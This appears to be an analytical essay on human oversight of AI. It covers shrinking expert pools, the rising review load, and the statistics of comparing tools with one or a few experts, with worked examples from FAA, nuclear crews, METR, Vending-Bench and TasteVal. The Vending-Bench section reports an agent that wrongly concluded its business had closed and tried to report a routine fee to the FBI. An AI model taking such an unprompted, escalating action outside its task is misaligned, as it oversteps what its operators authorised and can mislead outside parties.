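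The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for those who had coded by hand. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which people overseeing coding agents also have to do. Because the programmers were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But they took the quiz immediately after a single session, so the results don't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of regular work.

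Fewer people are studying computing, too. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Over two years, these programmes lost 18 percent of their undergraduates and 27 percent of their graduate students. Press reports link the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

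The recent fall in enrolment does not explain the present shortage, because the missing students would have needed years to become ready to oversee a large system. It may worsen a later shortage, particularly if junior jobs also disappear. Junior engineers learn how a system behaves by fixing small bugs, so a company that gives all those bugs to an agent has to find another way to teach them. However, enrolment had grown quickly until recently, and some of the missing students might never have gone into operations.

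### More work to oversee

AI is producing more work that people should check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code, found that most respondents had more pull requests to review because of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before accepting it. Most respondents also described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure.

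A company can respond by training more reviewers or by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI, which they did. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Late in the study, the firm began letting some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval.

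The changes written by AI were larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41. After the order to double output, they also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even allowing for their size. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. Many of the skipped reviews may have been unnecessary. Some faults may also have gone unnoticed, since developers reverse a change only after someone finds a problem.

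European law will make it harder for some organisations to economise on overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, resist automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

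These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The Act does not set a test, a number of training hours or a minimum hit rate for overseers. An organisation could therefore formally comply by sending existing staff on a short course, which would do little to increase the number of people who can find faults.

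### Whether better jobs would end the shortage

Some of the apparent shortage of experts may come from how employers pay and use the ones they have. In 2024, about 22 percent of the FAA's facilities were more than 15 percent below their staffing standard, while 24 percent were more than 15 percent above it. Between 2010 and 2024, only 18 percent of controllers' moves out of overstaffed facilities were to understaffed ones. The National Academies note that the FAA relies on controllers to volunteer for transfers and has seldom used its power to pay them to move. Reallocation has limits, however, because eight of the high-altitude centres were badly short of staff and no high-altitude centre had a surplus.

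Scheduling also affects how many controllers are needed. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic. The FAA calculates that it could meet its staffing targets with its current workforce if they spent five. Its 2026 plan also lowered the national target from 14,633 controllers to 12,563. According to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*, the controllers' union helped develop the old target but not the new one.

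The size of the shortage thus depends partly on how long one person can safely work at the screen. The FAA's average was 4.7 hours in 2008 and has stayed below five every year since. Mackworth's participants began missing signals after half an hour, although directing traffic is much busier than watching a pointer. An extra hour may be safe with well-timed breaks, but the FAA's calculation can't show whether it is, because it measures hours worked and not missed conflicts between aircraft.

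Better pay seems to keep some experts in their jobs. In 2025 the FAA offered bonuses to controllers who were old enough to retire. Almost 400 controllers and supervisors accepted, at a total cost of about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 each, and none of them needed further training. Many would have stayed anyway, since only 24 percent of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility, but the FAA credits the bonus with retaining them all.

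Training can sometimes be shorter. The power company Duke Energy has cut its reactor operator programmes from between 15 and 24 months to 12, according to the industry body NEI in *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Nuclear Workforce*, by contrast, calls the usual 18 to 24 months "irreducible". Duke's redesign aimed for every candidate to pass the NRC exam. NEI's summary is promotional and does not report how the graduates performed later, but it is good evidence that the usual length is partly habit. The FAA also reports that tower simulators cut training time by 27 percent.

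Neither of these examples involves AI tutors. The evidence that AI can shorten an overseer's training is weaker, though Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason for hope. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it. Those who handed the task over to it did much worse. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better scorers may just have been keener to learn.

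Higher pay and better schedules work fastest where qualified people already exist but are leaving or working in the wrong place. They do much less for a system that only three engineers understand. A higher salary may attract a fourth, but that engineer will still need to learn how the system behaves normally and then wait for failures to learn from.

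## What one expert's result can show

When only three engineers understand a system, an evaluator may get one of them for a week. The engineer can judge hundreds of cases in that week, which makes the test look large. But those judgments are much better evidence about that engineer than about the other two, or about people who monitor similar systems elsewhere.

### Many cases, one person

Suppose the engineer judges 200 logs and gets 80 percent right. Another 200 logs of the same kind would give a slightly different score by chance. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The engineer's true accuracy is therefore probably between 74 and 86 percent.

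A different engineer might have scored 70 or 90 percent on the same logs. Between-expert variance is how much true performance differs from one expert to another, and extra logs do nothing to reduce its effect. When n experts all judge the same k cases, their average score estimates the performance of experts in general with a variance of

Var = σ²(expert)/n + σ²(case)/k + σ²(expert×case)/(nk)

Here σ²(expert) is the variance between experts, and σ²(case) measures how much harder some cases are than others for all experts. σ²(expert×case) covers cases that are hard for one expert and easy for another, along with random slips. The standard error is the square root of the total.

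Suppose experts' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, so σ²(expert) is 100. At 80 percent accuracy, a single right-or-wrong judgment has a variance of about 1,600 on the same scale. Suppose 600 of that comes from the difficulty of the cases and 1,000 from the combination of expert and case.

| Test | Expert term | Case term | Expert×case term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
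| 1 expert, 200 cases | 100 | 3 | 5 | 10.4 points |
| 1 expert, 2,000 cases | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.0 points |
| 5 experts, 200 cases | 20 | 3 | 1 | 4.9 points |

The engineer's 80 percent is thus accurate to about 3 points as a measure of that engineer, but only to about 10 points as a measure of experts in general. Testing the engineer on ten times as many logs would barely reduce the 10-point error. Testing four more experts would cut it by half, though their time may cost more than the evaluator can afford. The evaluator also needs another source for the 10-point standard deviation, because one person's results can't show how much people differ.

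The number of cases can mislead too. An expert who reads 1,000 logs and catches 14 of 20 planted faults has a hit rate of 70 percent, but that figure is based on only the 20 logs with faults. Even as an estimate of that one expert's hit rate, it has a standard error of about 10 points, and that standard error is valid only if the cases are independent. If the logs all come from the same outage, an expert who recognises the cause once may get nearly all of them right, and the evaluator has in effect tested the expert on one case.

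Having the tool and the expert judge the same cases removes some of the error, since a hard set of logs tends to lower both scores. It does not remove the variance between experts, because a stronger expert would have raised the human score without changing the tool's.

### What one win proves

Suppose a tool outscores the only expert in an evaluation, and the evaluator picked that expert at random. Let q be the share of all experts who would score lower than the tool on the same test. The tool's chance of winning was then q. If q were 5 percent, the tool would win 5 percent of the time, which is the usual cut-off for ruling out luck, so the 95 percent lower bound on q is 5 percent. One win is therefore good evidence that the tool beats at least one expert in twenty, but not that it beats a larger share.

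If the tool beats n randomly chosen experts out of n, the probability of that result was q multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a lower bound of

q = 0.05^(1/n)

which is 55 percent for five wins and 74 percent for ten. An evaluator who wanted to show that a tool beats at least 90 percent of experts would need 29 wins in a row.

These figures are lower bounds, not best estimates. A tool that has won once may well beat most experts, but one win is not enough evidence to conclude that it does.

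The calculation assumes that the expert was chosen at random from a defined group, such as everyone licensed to operate a certain reactor. Evaluators usually take whoever is available, and available experts may differ from the rest. An evaluator who picked the best expert could argue that beating that person implies beating everyone else. That argument requires a good way to identify the best expert, and Burgman and colleagues found that experts' ratings of one another were only weakly related to accuracy.

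It also assumes that the evaluator would have published a loss. Suppose a tool beats 20 percent of experts, and its maker tests it against four experts separately but reports only wins. The maker has a 59 percent chance of getting at least one win to report.

The result also depends on which cases are in the test. If the tool scores 82 percent and the expert 80 percent on 200 logs, another set of logs could easily reverse the order. So q is the share of experts who would score lower than the tool on that test, which may not be the share who are less skilled than the tool. If five experts judge the same logs, any advantage those logs happen to give the tool affects all five comparisons, so five wins for the tool are weaker evidence about other logs than the 55 percent bound suggests.

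Readers can check these assumptions only if evaluators describe how they chose their experts and ran the comparison. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. They argue that the methods lack the rigor and documentation needed to measure the difference between people and models reliably, even though developers often use such baselines to support claims that a model is superhuman.

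### Using the size of the lead

The lower bound on q depends only on the number of wins, so it is the same whether a tool wins by 1 point or by 30. To use the margin, an evaluator needs to know how much experts' scores vary.

Crawford and Howell published a test for a similar problem in 1998. Neuropsychologists often want to know whether a patient's score is abnormal when they have only a few healthy people for comparison. The test statistic is

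t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

where x is the single score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n people in the comparison group. The evaluator looks up t in a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This allows for the fact that a small group gives only a rough idea of the true mean and spread. It also assumes that scores in the wider population follow a normal distribution.

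In an evaluation of an oversight tool, the tool takes the patient's place and the experts are the comparison group. Suppose five experts score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent, and the tool scores 92. The experts' mean is 80 and their standard deviation is 7.9, so t is 1.39 with four degrees of freedom. The one-sided p-value is 0.12, which is also an estimate of the share of experts who would outscore the tool. Treating the five experts' mean and standard deviation as exact would give 6 percent, making the tool look more exceptional than the data justify.

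The test assesses where the tool would rank among experts. An ordinary t-test of the experts' mean against 92 instead assesses whether the tool beats the average expert, and it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The same five scores are therefore good evidence that the tool is better than the average expert, but weak evidence that it is better than nearly all of them. On its own, the statement that the tool "significantly outperformed experts" could mean either.

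With one expert, there are zero degrees of freedom and so no standard deviation to put into the formula. With two experts, the formula gives a result, but it is almost useless, as the last column of this table shows.

| Experts tested | Lower bound on share beaten, if the tool beats them all | Lead over the experts' mean needed for an estimated place in the top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | cannot be calculated |
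| 2 | 22% | 7.7 standard deviations |
| 3 | 37% | 3.4 standard deviations |
| 5 | 55% | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 10 | 74% | 1.9 standard deviations |

In *Program*, Crawford provides free software for the test and recommends a newer version, which adds confidence limits for how unusual the score is. Those limits are worth reporting here because an estimate that 12 percent of experts would beat the tool is very uncertain when it comes from five people.

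### How much experts differ

An evaluator with one expert could borrow an estimate of the variance between experts from another field. Radiology has some of the best data. In *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists* (Beam, Layde and Sullivan, 1996), 108 radiologists from 50 randomly chosen accredited centres read the same 79 mammograms. The researchers knew from biopsies or two years of follow-up which women had cancer.

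The radiologists' highest and lowest hit rates differed by at least 40 percentage points. Their false alarm rates, meaning how often they recommended biopsies for women without cancer, varied by at least 45 points. Accreditation programmes at the time checked the equipment and image quality, but not whether radiologists read the images accurately.

Some of this variation reflects differences in caution rather than skill. Beam and colleagues also compared the area under each reader's ROC curve, which measures how well the reader separates cancers from normal cases across all levels of caution. The area varied by up to 11 percent between readers.

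The gap between the best and worst of 108 people is larger than the gap between two typical people. If the radiologists' hit rates followed a normal distribution, the range would be about five standard deviations, so a 40-point range implies a standard deviation of about 8 points. Some of that spread is chance, because each radiologist read only 79 mammograms. If each reader's standard error were 5 points, the true standard deviation between experts would be √(64 − 25), or about 6 points. The 10 points in the earlier example is therefore somewhat high for these radiologists.

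Work in a nuclear control room is closer to monitoring an automated system. The International HRA Empirical Study put 14 crews of licensed operators through simulated accidents at Halden in Norway. HRA, or human reliability analysis, is a family of methods for predicting operators' errors, and the researchers wanted to compare its predictions with what the crews did.

In the basic scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, where heat passes from the reactor's radioactive water to the clean water that becomes steam. Radiation alarms went off almost immediately, and crews had 20 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged generator. In the harder scenario, a steam pipe also broke at about the same time and the remaining radiation indicators failed, which hid the leak. Crews had 25 minutes in that scenario.

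*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that one of 14 crews missed the time limit in the basic scenario and seven missed it in the harder one. Times ranged from 10 to 21 minutes in the basic scenario and from 20 to 45 minutes in the harder one. An evaluator who tested only one crew on the harder scenario would have been as likely to conclude that professionals can find the leak in time as that they cannot.

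The crews' order also changed. The crew that took 45 minutes in the harder scenario had been in the middle of the group in the basic scenario, and the only crew to miss the limit in the basic scenario met it in the harder one. σ²(expert×case) measures reversals like these, though some may be luck, since each crew attempted each scenario only once.

On other tasks, crews in the same conditions did not differ. Later in the harder scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crew had tried to close it. The seven crews whose indicator showed the valve as open all ordered a backup valve shut within five minutes, while the seven whose indicator wrongly showed it as closed all failed to do so. Testing one crew from each group would have shown the same result. One expert's result is more informative when the display either clearly shows the fault or hides it completely than when diagnosis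 depends on judgment.

The researchers trace much of the variation to differences in how crews divided tasks, shared information and made decisions. Small differences in their early actions changed the state of the plant and the timing of later cues. A crew therefore counts as one expert in the variance formula, regardless of its size.

The study probably overstates how much crews differ in ordinary work, because its designers made some scenarios difficult partly to bring out variation. Some time limits were also stricter than the ones safety analysts normally use. In another scenario, which involved a loss of cooling water and misleading level indicators, seven of ten crews missed the stricter limit because they failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. All seven started it within the next 25 minutes, so every crew passed under the looser limit.

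Fourteen crews is a lot for a simulator study, but the researchers still treat it as a small sample. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, by the same reasoning as the one-win bound.

### Vending-Bench and its one human

An early test of AI agents shows how much readers can learn from one person's score. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Its score was its net worth at the end. Each model played five times.

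One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played for five hours, using a chat interface with the same tools as the models, and finished with $844.05. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,217.93. Sonnet is now an old model, and the result matters here only as an example of the method.

The baseline came from one person who was new to the task, so it was not an expert baseline. If that person was chosen at random from such beginners, and Sonnet's average counts as a win, the lower bound on the share of beginners Sonnet beats is 5 percent. The result does not show how Sonnet would compare with someone who runs vending machines for a living.

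Sonnet beat the person on average, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500, so the person did better than at least two of them. The Crawford and Howell test can also be reversed, with the person as the single case and Sonnet's runs as the comparison group. The published figures imply that the runs had a standard deviation of at least $1,579, so the absolute value of t is at most 0.8. By this test, the person's $844 would have been an unremarkable score for Sonnet, although the test assumes a normal distribution, which five runs split between failures and large successes do not fit well.

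The person also had less simulated time. Their five hours covered 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 120 days on average. Each model run ended after 2,000 messages or bankruptcy. Sonnet gained about $14 per simulated day and the person about $5, so the extra time explains only part of the gap. A person with more time might also have learned to earn more per day.

Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that they cannot compare variances with a single human sample, but they expect that human variance "would be much lower". Their main evidence is that every model went bankrupt in some runs, whereas the human player, when asked, considered bankruptcy very unlikely however many times they played. This comparison relies on one player's confidence in their own future results after one game, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to skill.

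The way the models failed is better evidence. They often treated an order as delivered once its expected delivery date came, failed to restock the machine, and then turned to something irrelevant. In one run, Sonnet decided that its business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Most people would probably just check later whether the order had arrived, so it is plausible that they would rarely have disastrous runs.

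But profits can vary widely even when bankruptcy is rare. Backlund and Petersson note that some successful strategies earn much more than others, and that the person missed things Sonnet noticed, such as higher sales on certain days. The person's prediction also covers only how much their own results would vary if they played again, while a claim about people in general depends on how much results vary from person to person.

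*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark in a similar setting, had the opposite result. Three people with no e-commerce experience each ran a simulated online shop for 365 simulated days, spread over five real days. They finished with average net assets of about 218,000 yuan. The best combination of model and agent software averaged about 59,000 yuan, or 27 percent of that.

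The models were newer and much stronger than Sonnet, so progress in AI cannot explain the reversal. The task was different, and the people had days rather than hours to learn it. Three people is also still a very small sample. If all three finished ahead of the best model, the lower bound on the share of such beginners who would do so is 37 percent. Together, the two benchmarks give good reason not to treat either human score as the level of "human performance" at running a business.

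### What a single expert does establish

One expert's success shows that the task is possible. If an engineer finds 19 of 20 planted faults and can explain how, the logs contained enough information to find those 19, so missing data can't be the reason a tool misses them. The crew that isolated the hidden leak in 20 minutes showed that the control room's instruments were sufficient, even though half the crews took too long. One expert's failure shows much less, because the next expert might succeed.

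The engineer's explanation matters because a correct diagnosis may be a lucky guess. An evaluator can ask which log lines indicated the fault and check whether those lines distinguish it from normal behaviour.

One expert's result can also disprove a claim about all experts. If a company says that its tool finds more faults than any engineer could, one engineer who reliably finds more is enough to refute the claim. Similarly, one experienced engineer who reliably does worse than a tool on a given set of faults refutes a sceptic's claim that no tool can outperform an experienced engineer on that set. The 200 cases are useful here because the evaluator has to measure that one engineer well enough to rule out luck.

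Testing a single expert first is also a cheap way to find flaws in the test before paying four more experts to judge the same cases. The engineer may ask whether a slow run that eventually finishes correctly counts as a fault, which the instructions should have made clear. Or the engineer may disagree with the answer key on a dozen logs, and a closer look may show that the key is wrong on half of them.

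Finally, the evaluator may not need to generalise. If a company has one overseer for a system and wants to know whether a tool would catch faults that this person misses, that person's results are what it needs. If three engineers know the system and the evaluator tests all three, the expert term disappears from the error for that team, because no expert is left untested. The conclusion applies only to those three, and only until one leaves or the system changes.

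### The defence of small samples

Some psychologists argue that studying a few people closely is often better than studying many people briefly. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that Gustav Fechner did much of his work on perception the same way. Their findings have held up for more than a century. Smith and Little acknowledge that many other studies of one person have been forgotten, but these two successes show that a small sample does not make a finding unreliable.

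They mainly argue that in a small study with many trials per person, each participant is a complete experiment, so three people who show the same pattern are three replications. Large studies usually average over people and treat the differences between them as error, but averages can hide what every individual does. If each learner improves suddenly but at a different moment, the group's average rises smoothly, and a researcher who looks only at the average will think that people learn gradually.

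A baseline averaged across experts can hide differences between them when expertise is fractionated, meaning that each expert is skilled at some parts of the job but not others. If two engineers are good at finding different kinds of fault, their average performance describes neither of them and would mislead a company deciding which one to pair with a tool.

Smith and Little draw many of their examples from vision research, where studies often report results from two or three observers, some of them members of the laboratory. Such studies work because the measurements are precise, the theories make exact numerical predictions, and experienced observers differ little from one another. Researchers also adjust the test to each person, for example by setting an image's contrast relative to the faintest contrast that person can detect.

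An expert baseline has few of these advantages, and adjusting the difficulty to each observer would defeat its purpose. That adjustment removes differences in ability so that the researcher can study a process that people share, but an evaluator who wants to know how good experts are needs to measure those differences. Smith and Little accept this limit, writing that inferences about populations are "evidently central" to studies of individual differences. Claiming that a tool outperforms experts in general also requires an inference about a population.

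The small-sample approach suits questions about how one person's performance changes. An evaluator could have three engineers each judge hundreds of logs, some with a tool's help and some without, in random order. If all three catch more faults with the tool, that is good evidence the tool helps people like them, even if their hit rates range from 60 to 90 percent. The same design could test whether detection gets worse as an overseer watches more agents at once.

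Smith and Little note that testing one person repeatedly requires that one trial not affect the next. An observer can judge the brightness of a light thousands of times, but an engineer who has diagnosed a fault will recognise it when it appears again. The evaluator therefore needs new faults of similar difficulty for each condition, and it is hard to produce hundreds of realistic faults that an experienced engineer has not seen before.

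## How training cost limits the number of experts tested

An evaluator usually has to pay to train a second expert before getting any judgments from that person. Having the first expert judge another case takes only a little more of that expert's time. An evaluator with limited money therefore has a reason to collect many judgments from few people, even when variance between experts is the larger source of error.

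### What a baseline costs

Some costs arise once for every expert. The evaluator has to find the person, agree a contract, arrange access to the logs and teach them the system. Two weeks of training at $120 an hour costs $9,600, plus the time of the teacher, who is often one of the few existing experts. Two weeks may be enough for an experienced engineer to learn a modest system, but not for anyone starting from scratch.

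Each case adds other costs. An engineer who takes 25 minutes to read a log costs $50 at the same rate, and somebody has to prepare the log, for example by planting a fault in it.

Dropouts raise the training cost per expert tested. If training costs $10,000 per person and one in five trained experts leaves before the test, the evaluator spends $12,500 on training for each expert tested. Failed attempts can be just as expensive when the evaluator is measuring how long a task takes, because someone who never finishes has no completion time. In a test of accuracy, a wrong diagnosis still counts as a result.

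Supervision adds to the cost of testing people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, recorded the screens and voices of the people it paid to attempt software tasks. Reviewers checked the recordings for signs of cheating, and the researchers discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

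Experts who have seen the answers cannot take the same test again. If an evaluator finds an ambiguous instruction after four engineers have finished, the evaluator must correct it and then either write new cases or train new engineers. Trying the test on one engineer first avoids some of this waste, but that engineer can't be tested on those cases later.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose training costs c_p per expert and each case costs c_i. Testing n experts on k cases each costs

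B = n(c_p + k × c_i)

If every expert gets separate cases, the variance formula for an average score becomes simpler:

Var = (σ²(expert) + σ²(case)/k) / n

Here σ²(case) is the whole variance of a single judgment, including luck and the difficulty of the case. Replacing n with B/(c_p + k × c_i) and multiplying out leaves only two terms that depend on k. One of them, σ²(expert) × c_i × k, grows with the number of cases. The other, σ²(case) × c_p / k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

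k* = √((c_p/c_i) × (σ²(case)/σ²(expert)))

The budget does not appear in the formula, so an evaluator with more money should hire more experts and give each the same number of cases as before.

Suppose a study has a budget of $50,000, training costs $10,000 per expert, and each case an expert judges costs $50. If the experts are like those in the earlier example, 80 percent accurate on average with a 10-point spread, σ²(case) is about 1,600 and σ²(expert) is 100. The best number of cases per expert is then √(200 × 16), or about 57. At 57 cases each, the budget covers 3.9 experts, so the nearest practical choice is four experts with 50 cases each.

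| Experts | Cases each | Spent on training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | $10,000 | 10.1 points |
| 2 | 300 | $20,000 | 7.3 points |
| 3 | 133 | $30,000 | 6.1 points |
| 4 | 50 | $40,000 | 5.7 points |

Training a fifth expert would use up the budget and leave nothing for cases. The four-expert plan spends 80 percent of the budget on training and produces a quarter as many judgments as the one-expert plan, but it cuts the error by more than 40 percent. Most of that reduction comes from adding the second and third experts, so an evaluator who can find only three loses little accuracy.

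The evaluator has to guess the spread between experts in advance, but the conclusion does not depend much on the guess. If the spread were 5 points instead of 10, the best plan would be to test three experts on 133 cases each. The error would be 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for one expert tested on 800 cases.

The price of training matters more. At $2,000 per expert, the same budget would pay for 15 experts with 26 cases each and reduce the error to 3.3 points. Once training costs $25,000 or more, the evaluator can afford only one expert. A one-expert baseline may therefore be the only one available for a system that takes months to learn.

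The formula applies to overall accuracy, and a hit rate is harder to measure. If 2 percent of logs are faulty, a set of 50 contains one faulty log on average, which is far too few. The evaluator can make half the logs faulty, but experts may then search harder than they would at work, where faults are rare.

### METR's human baselines

METR has published the best-documented baselines for long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues timed people on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They summarised each model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The people built and repaired software rather than monitoring it, so the study is evidence of what expert testing costs but not of how well people oversee a system.

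People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR employees made about 250 of these attempts, on tasks that take a few seconds. Nearly all the hours therefore went into longer tasks, which take from a minute to about 30 hours. METR gave these to contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience.

On the short tasks, 95 percent of attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, 286 attempts succeeded. The paper gives the total number of attempts on these as 558 in one place and as about 460 or 454 in others, so the success rate was between 51 and 63 percent. METR got one usable completion for roughly every nine hours of attempts. Kwa and colleagues assume an expert's salary is $143.61 an hour. At that rate, each success would have cost about $1,270 and all 286 about $363,000, excluding bonuses, recruitment and supervision. METR's actual costs may have been quite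 different.

Even so, 21 of the 97 tasks in the largest set of longer tasks had no usable human time, so the researchers estimated how long they would take. The other longer tasks had an average of three or four successful attempts each. One of the paper's main authors later wrote, in a note for METR, that creating tasks and collecting baselines were both "super expensive", so the team did the least work that would give a robust result.

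Many of the failures had little to do with skill. METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others, and contractors could often earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to a task that suited them better. They were paid for up to eight hours per task, yet the task length at which half of them succeeded was only about an hour and a half, a figure Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low.

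They therefore used only successful attempts to measure a task's length, which creates a bias of its own. Suppose five of ten engineers finish a task in four hours and the other five give up after six. Dropping the failures makes it a four-hour task, although the other five would have needed more than six, if they could do it at all. This makes tasks look shorter and models less capable than they are. The bias is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

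*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reports that counting the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent but changed the estimated doubling time of those horizons by less than 10 percent. METR's main claim is about the trend, so it still holds. A claim that a tool is as good as an expert is about the level of performance, so leaving out failures can undermine it much more.

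Motivation can matter even more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, compares Claude with METR's contractors instead of with a fixed success rate of 50 percent. The figure in the title is the task length up to which Claude is at least as reliable as the contractors were. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure falls to 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Paying experts too little to persist may therefore make the baseline nearly useless.

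Kwa and colleagues also compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on several real issues. The contractors, who had never seen the code, took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and produced a solution that still needed changes. The published results list only one contractor's time per issue, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the gap is large enough that an evaluator who skips training to save money can't treat the results as a baseline for experts who know the system.

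### When models outgrow the tasks

Longer tasks cost more to baseline, and METR has needed them as models have improved. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before, and estimated the rest. By the spring, models had nearly saturated the enlarged suite, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

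*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The update also includes work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful.

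METR is thus relying more on experts' estimates and judgments, and less on timing them. An estimate can take minutes where an attempt would take weeks, but it can be wrong. On an existing coding benchmark, Kwa and colleagues found that people had underestimated how long the easiest tasks would take contractors. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes another way to save money, which is to predict human completion times from models' performance instead of running a separate human study for each benchmark. Calibrating these predictions still requires some measured human times, which are scarcest for long tasks.

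METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either a newer Claude model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight. This pilot measures what a better model adds to a person's work, but nobody worked unaided, so it provides no baseline for human experts alone.

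Some of METR's recent work depends more on access than on paying people to attempt tasks. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions the way they can reanalyse METR's human task times.

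### TasteVal and the best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) shows how much a careful expert baseline now requires. The benchmark tests whether models can choose good machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, a coding agent runs it, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time.

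Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each. All had research experience directly related to their task. They paid each expert to prepare for 4 to 16 hours by reading about the field and writing a short literature review. The median expert then worked for 67 hours. At a salary of $119 an hour, a human run cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for the best model, Opus 5.5. All 24 human runs would have cost about $219,000.

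Here each attempt was expensive, while preparation cost no more than about $1,900 per person. If the variances had the same ratio as in the log-reading example, the allocation formula would give each expert only one or two tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each expert one. Their experts could start quickly because the tasks required knowledge of a field, not of one company's system, which an overseer would have taken much longer to learn.

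Even so, the experts were still learning the test while they took it. An AI monitor rejected experiments whose descriptions were too vague or broke other rules. It rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per run for the best experts and 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the human runs, the rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time and no expert ran out of working hours, so the rejections probably did not lower the experts' scores much, but they could in a monitoring test with a strict time limit.

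For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the expert baseline. This guards against bored or unlucky participants, but it also raises the baseline above the average expert. The larger of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two randomly chosen experts differ by 2σ/√π on average, so the better one scores

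σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

above the mean. If the mean is 80 percent and the standard deviation is 10 points, the expected baseline is about 86 percent. It rises to 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for the best of three, which was the average number per task in TasteVal, and to 1.54 for the best of ten. A tool's result against "the best expert" therefore depends partly on how many experts the evaluator could afford.

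The best score also partly reflects luck. Suppose two engineers judge 50 logs each and their true accuracy varies by 10 points. Chance adds to the spread of their scores, so the better score will average about 6.5 points above the mean, but the true accuracy of the engineer who earned it will average only about 4.9 points above the mean. If the evaluator tested that engineer again, the score would probably fall.

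Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is more impressive than beating the average expert would have been. But the interval reflects only variation between tasks and between the model's runs, because Jaffe and Sherburn held the experts' results fixed when they calculated it. They also report large differences in human performance, so the ratio could have been noticeably different with 24 other experts, and the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

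### Which tests get made

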